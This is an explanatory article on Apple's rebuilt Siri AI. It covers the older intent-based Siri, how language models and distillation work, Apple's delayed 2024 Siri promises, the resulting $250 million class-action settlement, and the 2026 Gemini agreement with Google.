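# Siri AI: Apple's Gemini-based assistant, from the 2024 promises to the 2026 release

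## Siri before 2024, and the ideas needed to follow the story

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant in Apple's phones, computers and watches. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it as a beta on 14 September. By late October it worked in six languages, but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the European Union (Blake, 2026, *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*). At the start of December, developers were testing iOS 27.3, the next iPhone software update, which adds four languages and many new actions in Apple's own apps (MacDailyNews, 2026, *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3*).

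The older Siri grew out of work at SRI International, a Californian research institute. A small company first released it as an app, and Apple bought the company in 2010 (Klie, *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S*, 2011). Apple built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011, in English, French and German, and called it a beta then too.

In the launch announcement, Apple (2011) wrote that Siri "understands context" and is "smart about using the personal information you allow it to access". Apple used very similar language for Siri AI in 2026. In 2011, the words covered the address book, where Siri could look up "Mom", and the phone's current location, which Siri used to interpret "here" in a question about traffic. Siri could also send an email, schedule a meeting or find a restaurant, but Apple did not list finding a fact in an old email.

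Apple brought Siri to the iPad in 2012, the Apple Watch and Apple TV in 2015, and the Mac in 2016, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Turns Six* (2017). The HomePod speaker followed in early 2018. The way Siri handled requests changed much less than the range of devices it ran on.

### How the older Siri handled a request

*Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, a 2019 paper by Apple researchers, describes the sequence. The example below applies it to "Remind me to call Mom when I get home", one of Apple's launch examples. The steps follow the paper, but the labels are illustrative.

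1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. In 2011 this part used technology from Nuance Communications, a speech company.
2. A classifier named the Domain Chooser assigns the text to one of more than 60 domains, meaning areas such as phone calls, alarms or the calendar. Here the right domain is reminders.
3. A second component marks the words that fill the blanks, or slots, in a request of that kind. "Call Mom" is the task and "when I get home" is the condition.
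4. The software combines domain and slots into an intent, a structured record that amounts to: create a reminder, task "call Mom", trigger "arrival at home".
5. Code that Apple's engineers wrote for this intent looks up the contact and the home address, saves the reminder and confirms it to the user.

In the last step, Siri fetched answers to factual questions from outside sources. The Kurzweil Library's *Apple intros new Siri ‘personal assistant’ for iPhone 4S* (2011) lists weather feeds, local business reviews and WolframAlpha, a search engine that computes answers. Siri gave the user web results when nothing better matched.

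The advantages of this design are that engineers write, and can test, every action Siri can take, and that a request that reaches the right code gives the same result each time. Errors usually come from misclassifying the request. If the classifier gives too much weight to the word "call" in "Remind me to call Mom", Siri will dial the number instead of setting a reminder. *Learning to Rank Intents in Voice Assistants* (Anantha, Chappidi and Dawoodi, 2020) treats this as a ranking problem. Speech recognition and language understanding produce several candidate intents, and the Apple researchers trained a model to score each one on how well it fits the words and whether the device could carry it out in the user's present situation. They reported a 33.3% improvement in robustness on the ranking task. Better ranking could not help, however, with the many requests whose correct intent was not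 among the candidates.

Siri could handle only a fixed set of request types at any given moment, although Apple kept adding to it. Each addition took work, and the 2019 paper describes a constant need for new training examples, because new domains arrived often and the coverage of existing ones changed with current events. When Apple opened Siri to other companies' apps in 2016, it did so only for a few categories, including messaging, payments, ride-hailing and internet calls. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reviewing a version of Siri from before Apple's launch, had concluded that it might be very useful for a very limited set of functions.

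Some requests fall outside the design. For example, a user asks, "When is Anna's wedding?" and Siri finds the calendar entry, 12 June in Lisbon. The user then asks, "What's the confirmation number for the hotel I booked there?"

The word "there" means Lisbon, which is clear only from the previous answer. Siri had handled some follow-up questions since 2017, but mostly ones engineers could foresee, such as "And on Sunday?" after a weather forecast. Even if Siri understood "there", the confirmation number is in an email from months ago. That email may not contain the word "wedding", or even "hotel" if the property's name doesn't include it, so a search for matching words could easily miss it. Once the software finds the right email, it must distinguish the confirmation number from a price, a phone number and a postcode, in a layout that differs between hotel chains. No domain covered all of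 this, and engineers could not write one for every such question, so Siri would most likely have returned a page of web results about hotels.

The second half of that request is close to one of Apple's examples for the new assistant. Apple (2026) said in its announcement of Siri AI that users could ask the assistant to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email.

### What language models changed

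OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a large language model, and most of the differences between Siri AI and the older Siri come from how such models work.

A language model is a neural network, a program that computes its output from its input using a very large number of adjustable values called **parameters**. The output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In training, engineers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 2%, the algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that probability higher. After trillions of such comparisons, the model has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, all spread across its parameters. A second, much shorter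 round of training, on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, teaches the model to respond helpfully to requests.

To produce an answer, the software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

A **foundation model** is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, such as summarising, translating or choosing an action in an app. The older Siri needed fresh examples for each new domain, whereas a foundation model can often do a new task from a description in plain words. A model is **multimodal** if it handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Google's Gemini models are multimodal foundation models. Apple used them in training the models behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available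 on September 14* (2026).

This design needs little extra engineering to handle conversation, and developers don't have to anticipate follow-up questions. At each turn, the software gives the model the whole exchange so far, along with the new question. When the user asks about the hotel "there", the word "Lisbon" is already in the input a few lines up, and a good model connects the two as it would connect a pronoun with a name in any other text. The context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, limits how much of the conversation it can use.

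These models sometimes invent things because the training described above rewards probable text and does not check statements against records. Suppose the model receives the question about the hotel but not the email. Its training data contains many sentences about hotel bookings followed by a code of eight or ten characters, so it can produce a similar code that belongs to no real booking. Researchers call such output a hallucination. Further training makes hallucinations rarer, partly by teaching the model to say that it lacks the information, but has not eliminated them.

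When Siri returns a page of irrelevant web results, the user can see at once that it has failed. If an assistant invents a hotel confirmation number, the user may not discover the error until check-in, because the number looks real. A fair comparison of the two designs therefore has to count plausible wrong answers as well as completed requests.

The usual remedy, called retrieval, is to find the relevant document first and add its text to the model's input, so that the model can copy the number instead of guessing it. This helps a great deal with personal questions, because a general model's training data does not include one user's mailbox. But the search can return the wrong document. If it finds the booking for last year's trip to Lisbon, the model may accurately report last year's number, which doesn't help the user.

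A language model only produces text, so to carry out an action, developers have it write a structured command, much like the older Siri's intent, which ordinary software then executes. That final step is the same as before, but the language model now does most of the sorting that leads up to it. A mistake in a command can do more harm than a mistake in an answer, because it can send a message or delete a file.

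Apple had no product of this kind when ChatGPT appeared. By July 2023, press reports said Apple was developing a language model codenamed Ajax, but Siri still used its older design at the end of that year.

### On the device or on a server

A model can run on the user's phone or computer, or on a server in a data centre that receives the request over the internet. The original Siri relied on Apple's servers. In *Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device*, Apple researchers Aas, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2023) described a system that interpreted requests entirely on the device. They found it more private, more reliable, faster, more expressive and more accurate than a server-based assistant.

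On those results, there was hardly any trade-off left. But their system only had to work out what a request means, which a fairly compact model can do well. Larger models are generally better at writing an email or answering questions on any topic, and a phone has little room for them.

A phone's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes. The iPhone 15 Pro has 8 gigabytes of working memory for everything it runs. Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits each, which lowers quality somewhat but shrinks the model to 1.5 gigabytes and leaves room for the user's apps. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, more than the phone's total memory, and one with a trillion takes up 500.

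Memory also limits speed. A conventional model uses all its parameters to produce each token, so the processor has to read them all from memory every time. If the processor can read 60 gigabytes a second, a plausible figure for a recent phone, the 1.5-gigabyte model can produce at most 40 tokens a second. The 10-gigabyte model, if it fit, would produce at most six, which is slower than many people read. This work also drains the battery.

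A server avoids these limits because it can spread a very large model over several powerful processors, but the user needs a connection and has to wait for the request to travel there and back. Setting a timer is therefore faster on the phone, while a long answer from a large model may well arrive sooner from a data centre. Each request to a server also costs its operator money. Apple sets daily limits on the features that depend on servers, including Siri AI, and Blake reported that the company plans to sell expanded access.

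Privacy is the hardest of these drawbacks to measure. Encryption protects a request on its way to the server, but in ordinary systems the server has to decrypt the request before a model can process it. The user then has to trust whoever runs the server. For the hotel question, the request might include the text of several private emails. A company can promise to delete such data, or it can try to build servers that prevent anyone from keeping or reading it, as Apple aims to do with Private Cloud Compute.

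Most assistants of this type use a small model on the device for quick or simple work and larger models on servers for the rest. Siri AI does too, as did the set of features that came before it.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is the name Apple gave that set of features on 10 June 2024 at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), the June event where it previews the autumn's software. The brand covers many features and several models, all built into the operating systems of the iPhone, iPad and Mac. At first it included tools that rewrite or proofread text, summaries of notifications, image generation and a way to remove unwanted objects from photos. Apple's own models handled most tasks, with one of about 3 billion parameters running on the device and a larger one on Private Cloud Compute. For some requests, Siri could offer to pass the question to ChatGPT, with the user's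 permission. The features were free but needed recent hardware. Among iPhones on sale at the time of the announcement, only the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max could run them. Apple released the first features to the public on 28 October 2024. At WWDC it had also shown a more personal Siri that would find facts in the user's messages and mail and act inside apps.

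## June 2024 to spring 2026: the Siri features Apple promised and did not ship

Apple showed two sets of changes to Siri in June 2024 and released the easier set between October and December of that year. RedShark News described a conference demonstration of these changes in which the presenter corrected the location halfway through a question about the weather, and Siri answered for the right place. Siri also handled a follow-up request that depended on the previous one. The same set of changes let users type to Siri, ask it how to do things on an Apple device, or let it pass a question to ChatGPT.

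The harder set was the more personal Siri. Apple did not ship it in 2024, in 2025 or in the first half of 2026.

### What Apple promised

The keynote was a recorded video, in which Kelsey Peterson, a director of machine learning at Apple, presented three new abilities. Personal context meant that Siri could find and use facts in the user's own messages, mail, photos and apps. Onscreen awareness meant that it could use whatever the display was showing. Siri would also carry out many more actions, both inside single apps and across several. Apple (2024) gave further examples in its press release of 10 June. Between them, the video and the release contain eight promises that someone with a finished product could check:

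1. Find an item from a vague memory of it. For "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", Siri would find the episode whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email.
2. Combine a personal fact with live information. For "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri would find the flight details and check them against real-time flight tracking.
3. Keep using personal facts as the conversation goes on. After the flight question, Peterson asked about the lunch plan and then how long it would take to get there from the airport.
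4. Read a fact from a photo and put it to use. With a form open, Siri would find a picture of the user's driver's licence, read the number and type it in.
5. Act on what is on the screen. When a friend texts a new address, the user could say, "Add this address to his contact card."
6. Take hundreds of new actions inside apps, such as "Bring up that article about cicadas from my Reading List". In the video, Peterson also had Siri improve the look of a photo.
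7. Carry something from one app to another, as in "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia". Peterson had Siri add the improved photo to a note.
8. Do such things in other companies' apps as well. iMore's *The era of Apple Intelligence is here* explained that developers would connect their apps through App Intents, the programming framework in which an app declares what Siri may do with it.

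The first four depend on personal context, the fifth on onscreen awareness, and the last three on app actions. Many real requests would need more than one of these abilities. To send the barbecue photos to Malia, for instance, Siri has to identify the right photos and the right Malia.

Apple gave no separate date for these eight features. It wrote that Apple Intelligence would arrive in beta that autumn and that some features would follow "over the course of the next year", which most readers would take to mean by about June 2025. In July 2024, the developer Michael Tsai wrote on his blog about a Siri release in spring 2025.

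The release was also inconsistent about tense. In the main text, Apple mostly wrote that Siri "will be able to" do these things, but the caption under a picture of Siri finding a friend's book recommendations reads "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Someone who looked only at the pictures and captions probably could not tell that the feature was still to come.

Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024 with a campaign built on Apple Intelligence. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey spots an acquaintance at a party, can't remember his name, and asks Siri for the name of the person they met at a certain café a couple of months earlier. Siri answers at once. This is the first kind of request on the list, and no iPhone on sale at the time could handle it.

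The National Advertising Division, a US industry body that reviews advertisements, later examined Apple's claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now". It found that the wording conveyed that the updated Siri was available at launch.

### The postponements

On 7 March 2025, Apple said in a statement to John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, that it would take "longer than we thought" to deliver Siri's awareness of personal context and its ability to act within and across apps. The company expected to release these features "in the coming year". Apple then withdrew the Ramsey commercial. The advertisements had been running for several months by then, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

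Two weeks later, Tim Cook, then chief executive, took Siri away from John Giannandrea, who had come from Google in 2018 and led Apple's work on AI. Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to turn research into products. Cook gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, the executive behind the Vision Pro headset, who would report to the head of software, Craig Federighi. Giannandrea kept some research teams until December 2025, when Apple announced his retirement and hired Amar Subramanya, a former Google engineer, to run its AI research.

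The choice of Rockwell suggests that Apple saw the problem as one of shipping a complicated product. He had experience doing that with the Vision Pro, which reached customers in working order, whatever its sales.

The personal Siri was still not ready at WWDC in June 2025. Federighi said in the keynote that the work needed more time, and Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, confirmed in interviews that "the coming year" meant 2026. Press reports then agreed that it would arrive in iOS 26.4, an update due around March 2026. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced their agreement on Gemini technology, and for a few weeks the spring date looked likely.

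Apple did not keep to its plan to release the features in iOS 26.4. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple's testers had run into new problems, with Siri sometimes failing to process requests properly or taking too long. It also reported that Apple was considering moving some of the features to iOS 26.5 or to iOS 27 in the autumn. Apple said only that it still expected to launch in 2026, which allowed for either release. On an earnings call that spring, Cook repeated that the personalised Siri would arrive during the year, and MacRumors reported in May that it would probably be part of iOS 27.

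Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the first announcement and almost two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale.

### Why it took so long

Federighi gave Apple's fullest explanation in a round of interviews in June 2025. Apple had designed two versions of the new Siri's architecture, V1 and V2. V1 was running when the company prepared the 2024 keynote, and Federighi said Apple had been confident of shipping it by December 2024 or, failing that, the following spring. Engineers spent months improving V1, but it never became reliable enough, and in spring 2025 Apple gave up on it and moved to V2. Federighi described V1 as roughly half of the V2 design, which would extend the same approach to all of Siri.

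At a staff meeting that August, Bloomberg reported, Federighi told employees that Apple had first tried a hybrid in which one system handled familiar commands such as timers, and another, based on a large language model, handled the new requests.

This approach made sense because the older system set timers quickly and almost always correctly, and hundreds of millions of people relied on it. But some requests need both systems. If a user says, "Remind me to leave when Mom's flight lands," the older code can create the reminder, but only the language model can find the flight. Siri has to detect that the request needs both, get the arrival time from the language model, and pass it to the reminder code in a format that code accepts. If the user then adds, "Actually, make it half an hour earlier," both systems have to identify what "it" refers to. Each new ability creates more of these handovers,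 and fixing one can easily break another.

The promised requests also required several steps, so small error rates compounded. To say when Mom's flight lands, Siri must identify Mom, find the right message, read the flight number and look up the flight. If each step works 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole request works about 81% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 66%.

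Apple's actual results were apparently in that range. According to Bloomberg, the executive Robby Walker told the Siri team in March 2025 that the features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time. In April, Tripp Mickle reported in The New York Times that internal tests had found errors in nearly a third of requests. These figures support Federighi's central claim. Few people would trust an assistant that fails on every third or fourth request to tell them when to leave for the airport, though it may be an impressive prototype.

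Press accounts also support Apple's account of the hybrid design. In *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (2025), Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett reported for Bloomberg that engineers trying to join the old and new parts of Siri would fix one fault and then see others appear.

Reporters and Apple gave different explanations of how the company got into this position. Wayne Ma, in *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* (2025), wrote for The Information that Siri's leaders had changed their minds several times about the basic design. At one stage they planned to use a small model on the phone and a large one on servers, then a single large server model, and then they changed course again. Mickle described a budget dispute in which Cook approved a large increase in spending on AI chips in 2023 and Luca Maestri, then the finance chief, cut the increase by more than half. Federighi mentioned neither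 in his interviews. Both could be true without contradicting him, since a team that is short of chips and keeps changing plans is more likely to end up with a compromise like V1.

Accounts of the 2024 video differ more sharply. Ma reported that the demonstration surprised members of the Siri team, who had not seen working versions of some of the features. Federighi and Joswiak denied that Apple had shown a mock-up, and Federighi said the company had filmed real software, with a real language model and real search. These accounts may both be accurate, since a prototype one group prepared for a handful of requests can be filmed long before colleagues have a build they can use. But Apple's confidence in a December release would still be hard to explain. Gurman and Bennett reported that Federighi tried the software on his own phone only weeks before the planned release in spring 2025, and was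 shocked to find that many of the advertised features, including the driver's licence request, did not work.

Rockwell gave a shorter explanation in June 2026, at a session for journalists after the WWDC keynote. He said that Apple had torn Siri down and rebuilt it from the ground up, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. This account is more drastic than Federighi's from the year before, in which about half of the new design already existed. Rockwell may have been thinking mainly of the older command system, which V1 had left in place.

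Neither executive's explanation covers the whole delay. The failure of V1 explains the March 2025 announcement, but Apple had already abandoned V1 by then, so that failure can't explain why the features missed iOS 26.4 a year later. If Bloomberg's report is right, the second design also had trouble with reliability and speed at a late stage. Requests that depend on many steps going right were probably hard under any architecture available to Apple, and the hybrid made them harder.

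### The class action

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in the Northern District of California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the postponement. Seven similar cases joined his. *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver* (Gioino, 2026) summarises the accusations as false advertising and unfair competition. The combined complaint, filed that July, ran to more than 200 pages and named 69 plaintiffs.

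The plaintiffs argued that Apple had advertised an "Enhanced Siri" that did not exist, and that people had bought iPhones because of it or had paid too much for them. The Mercury News' *Apple to pay iPhone buyers $250 million* gives the phones' prices as $599 to more than $1,200, and reports that the plaintiffs called the campaign a "bait and switch". The plaintiffs also cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature.

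Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had said from the start that the features would arrive over time, that it had already delivered more than 20 of them, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. The first argument is somewhat convincing as a defence of the press release, which referred to the following year. It seems weaker as a defence of the Ramsey commercial, which showed the feature in use and was meant to sell a phone already in shops.

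The plaintiffs hired Steven Gaskin, a survey expert, and Colin Weir, an economist, to estimate the harm in dollars. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) summarises their work. Gaskin used choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in price and features, and a statistical model estimates from their choices how much each feature is worth. He found that an iPhone with "AI Enhanced Siri" could sell for 5.5% more than one with "Basic Siri". Weir applied this premium to sales data. At an average price of about $1,110, it came to $61.06 per phone, or about $2.26 billion across 37,078,131 phones.

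That was the most the plaintiffs could hope for, and Apple had a good reply. The survey measured the value of a feature that never arrives, whereas Apple planned to deliver this one late and free of charge. A delay should cost the buyer less than 5.5%, and Apple maintained that the damages would disappear on delivery. The plaintiffs' position therefore weakened as the new Siri's release approached. Their own lawyers pointed to a 2013 case against Hewlett-Packard, in which a judge refused to let a class action go ahead because a software update had since given the buyers what they had paid for.

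The two sides agreed in principle in December 2025, after two days of mediation, and settled the details on a third day in March 2026. They signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, about 11% of Weir's figure, and none of it can return to the company.

In the agreement, Apple denies all wrongdoing and liability. Judge Noël Wise provisionally approved the deal on 17 July without ruling on the merits. AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement* quotes Apple's statement that the case concerned "the availability of two additional features". Apple did not name them there, but its March 2025 statement had also mentioned two features, personal context and app actions.

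The settlement also meant that no trial would test Apple's account of the delay. The company had handed over 14,471 documents and given sworn answers about how and when it developed the features. That evidence could have helped considerably to resolve the dispute between Apple and the reporters.

### Who can claim, and how much

The class consists of people living in the United States who bought an eligible iPhone there between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 and did not buy it to resell. Every model in the iPhone 16 range is eligible, including the cheaper 16e, and so are the two Pro versions of the iPhone 15. Claimants must also state that they expected one of the new Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive it. They can file a separate claim for each phone, on the settlement website or by post.

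Five of the named plaintiffs objected to treating all these buyers alike, arguing that some had much stronger claims than others. Wise rejected the objection in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), reasoning that the Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone.

The presumptive payment is $25 per phone, but it could rise to as much as $95 if few people file claims, or fall if many do. The lawyers may ask for up to $70 million in fees and expect expenses of no more than $600,000. Administration should cost about $5.4 million, and awards to the named plaintiffs would take another $130,000. If the court grants all of this, about $174 million would remain for buyers.

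| Phones with valid claims | Share of the 37 million | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | under $5 |

The rows for $95 and $25 match a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS, reported in Lake's *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (2026). In July, Wise thought payments were unlikely to reach the $95 cap because the administrator would contact nearly every buyer directly. But by November, early claims suggested a fairly high payment. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported the class lawyers' estimate that claimants would probably receive at least $61 per phone, the full premium from Gaskin's survey. On the figures above, that implies claims for no more than about 2.8 million phones. Claimants may well recover everything the experts said they had lost, mainly because owners would receive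 nothing for more than nine in ten eligible phones.

Tsai, writing when $25 looked more likely, doubted that it would much console someone who had spent over $800 on a phone for features that never came. But he couldn't think of a good alternative. An extended right of return would not help much a year later, when most buyers no longer have their old phone to go back to.

Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, object, or leave the settlement and keep the right to sue. Wise originally scheduled the final hearing for 29 September 2027, but MacTrast's *Apple’s Siri Lawsuit Settlement* and Lake both give the date as 24 February 2027. If Wise approves the deal, payments go out 60 days after it takes effect, though any appeal would delay them.

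Apple still faces two shareholder lawsuits over the delay that the settlement does not cover: a securities class action led by a Florida police pension fund, and a derivative suit, which shareholders bring in the company's name.

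## January 2026: the agreement with Google, and what "Gemini-based" means

While Apple's engineers were replacing V1 in 2025, the company was also testing other firms' language models as a possible core for Siri. Rockwell oversaw this search, codenamed Glenwood, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. The plan went much further than the 2024 ChatGPT arrangement, because an outside model would help work out what the user wanted and how to do it.

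### How Apple chose a supplier

By the end of June 2025, Apple had held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had asked both to train versions that could run on Apple's servers for testing, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025). Apple found Anthropic's models the best fit for Siri, as MacRumors' *Apple Could Use ChatGPT or Claude to Power Siri* (2025) reports, but the two companies disagreed about money. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic wanted a "multibillion-dollar annual fee that increases sharply each year" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2025). Apple therefore kept talking to other companies, and its engineers kept working on an in-house alternative.

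In 2024 Apple and Google came close to a deal for Gemini to answer Siri users' general-knowledge questions, but no feature came of it. At the start of November 2025, Gurman reported that Google had beaten Anthropic, more on price than on the quality of its models. APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, a repost of a CNET article citing Bloomberg, puts Google's price at $1 billion a year and Anthropic's at $1.5 billion. Anthropic's figure is hard to reconcile with the multibillion-dollar fee from June, unless Anthropic lowered its price or $1.5 billion was only the starting price.

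OpenAI may have made a "conscious decision" not to become Apple's supplier, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

Federighi pushed Apple to use an outside model. AppleInsider reported that he believed Apple's own models could not compete with Google's. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), he saw a third-party model as the way to finally ship the new Siri in 2026. Some members of the team that built Apple's models took some of his remarks as criticism of their work.

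Apple said publicly that it chose Google because Google had the most capable technology. That could be true even if price decided the choice, as long as the candidates were close in quality, and Apple was unlikely to announce that it had picked the cheaper one. But Apple has published no results from its comparison, and Anthropic was first in the only ranking that reached reporters, in June 2025.

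### The joint statement

Apple and Google announced the agreement on 12 January 2026 in a four-sentence statement, which Google (2026) published on its blog. The statement contains almost everything they have jointly confirmed.

- "Multi-year collaboration". The companies did not give the number of years, or say whether Apple may use other suppliers as well.
- "Based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". This describes the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, a name Apple already used for models it had built itself. The words about cloud technology became clearer in June, when Apple disclosed that it had trained the new models on cloud TPUs, which are Google's AI chips, and would run the largest one in Google's data centres.
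- "Help power future Apple Intelligence features". The word "help" leaves room for other models and other software. The features include "a more personalized Siri coming this year", a deadline that Apple met in September.
- "The most capable foundation". This was Apple's own judgement, made "after careful evaluation".
- "Continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". In January, readers had good reason to take this as a promise that Apple's own hardware would do all the work, because Private Cloud Compute then consisted of Apple's servers. Apple later extended the system to Google's data centres. The sentence stayed true, but only because the name now covers more.

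The companies did not disclose the price. On Apple's earnings call on 29 January, the analyst Ben Reitzes asked Cook whether Apple might share revenue with Google, as it does in search. Cook replied that Apple was not releasing the details, according to the transcript by Six Colors (2026).

The figures in circulation therefore come from reporters and their unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), published on 5 November, reported the two best-known figures, the annual fee and the 1.2 trillion parameters of a custom Gemini model, eight times as many as Apple's own server model had at the time. In March 2026, The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model*, by Jessica Lessin, Amir Efrati and Erin Woo, described Apple's rights over the technology.

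| Reported term | Reporter and date | What Apple has disclosed since |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 billion a year | Gurman, Bloomberg, 5 November 2025 | Nothing |
| Custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters | Gurman, Bloomberg, 5 November 2025 | Sizes for its on-device models, none for its server models |
| Gemini plans Siri's tasks and summarises information, on Apple's own servers | Gurman, quoted by 9to5Mac, November 2025 | The most capable model runs in Google's cloud |
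| Complete access to Gemini in Apple's data centres, with the right to make smaller models from it | Lessin, Efrati and Woo, The Information, March 2026 | Apple used Gemini's outputs to refine four of its models |

Gurman's record on this story is good but imperfect. He correctly named Google as the supplier two months before the announcement. In the same reports, he said that the new Siri was on track for spring 2026, which Apple missed, and that Google's model would run on Apple's servers, which is at best partly right. The fee and the parameter count are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them.

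### Three possible relations to Gemini

The phrase "based on Gemini" could describe three quite different arrangements.

Apple could white-label Gemini by sending each request, along with some instructions of its own, to the same model that Google's customers use, and putting the Siri name on the answer. Gruber (2026) thought the deal involved much more than this, mainly because Apple had the right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres.

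Apple could also adapt Gemini's weights, also called parameters. Its engineers would train a copy of Gemini further on their own examples, gradually changing the weights. The result would keep Gemini's architecture and most of what Google had taught it, but would respond the way Apple wanted and could learn to use Apple's software.

Or Apple could train a separate model on what Gemini produces. This is **distillation**: engineers use the outputs of one model, the teacher, to train another, the student, which is usually much smaller. For a model that summarises messages, it works roughly like this:

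1. The engineers collect a large number of messages like those the student will have to summarise.
2. The teacher writes a summary of each one. It may also write out its reasoning.
3. The engineers train the student on this text as they would on any other, which makes the teacher's words more probable.

If the engineers have full access to the teacher, they can use its probabilities as well as its words. Suppose that after "Anna is running", the teacher gives "late" a probability of 70%, "behind" 25% and some third word 5%. The finished summary contains only "late", but the probabilities also tell the student that "behind" is a reasonable choice. A common measure of how far the student still has to go is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

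D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for a token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. If the student gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20%, D is about 0.12. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so the training algorithm adjusts the student to make D smaller.

Apple apparently has full access to Gemini, so the student models it trains can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. This can work better than imitating answers alone, according to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*, which draws on The Information's report. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* compares this with Chinese AI companies' alleged practice of secretly training on a stronger model's answers without paying for the right. The Information's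 source also said that what Apple wants from Siri does not always match what Gemini is good at. The student models may therefore learn skills that a phone assistant rarely needs.

Apple had a practical reason to distil, since the reported custom model would be far too large for a phone.

### What the evidence supports

Apple's wording changed between January and June.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker or document | Wording |
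|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Joint statement | "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" |
| 8 June | Apple's research post | "custom-built in collaboration with Google" |
| 8 June | Federighi, to journalists | "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" |
| 8 June | Subramanya, to journalists | "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" |

Apple did not mention Gemini in the research post. In the keynote on the same day, it had come closer to the January wording, describing models that it developed with Google using the technologies behind the Gemini family (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*).

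9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* has the transcript of Federighi's remarks after the keynote. He mostly listed what Apple does not use: the Gemini app, Google's code on the device, the systems through which Google delivers models to its customers, and Google Search as a source of knowledge. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," he said. If that is accurate, Apple is not white-labelling, but it could still be using a model that Google made for Apple alone, or one that Apple adapted from Gemini's weights, because Google offers neither to its customers.

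According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Subramanya said that Apple had built four of the five new models for its own chips, trained them on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, and refined them with Gemini's outputs. Training on another model's outputs is distillation, but "refined" suggests that Apple used Gemini's outputs late in training and that the models did not learn everything from them.

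The designs also suggest that Apple's models are separate from Gemini. Apple describes its smaller on-device model and its main server model as successors to its own earlier ones. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that the larger on-device model uses a technique Apple's researchers described in a January 2025 paper, a year before the agreement. Engineers can't simply copy weights from Gemini into a network with a different structure.

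Apple's post leaves open the possibility that Apple adapted Gemini's weights. Apple wrote that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but did not say whose foundation it was, or whether "foundation" means actual weights or only the same data and training method. If it was a Gemini model, the January statement was literally accurate, and so was 9to5Mac's conclusion that Apple had started with Gemini's foundation models and then rebuilt and retrained them. If the foundation was Apple's own, "based on" was a generous description of help with the later training.

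The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, has the least clear connection to Gemini. Subramanya left it out of his sentence about Gemini's outputs and said only that it was similar in quality to Google's frontier models. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and Apple has not published its size or architecture. It is the most likely candidate for the custom model in Gurman's reports and may well be an adapted Gemini, but that is an inference.

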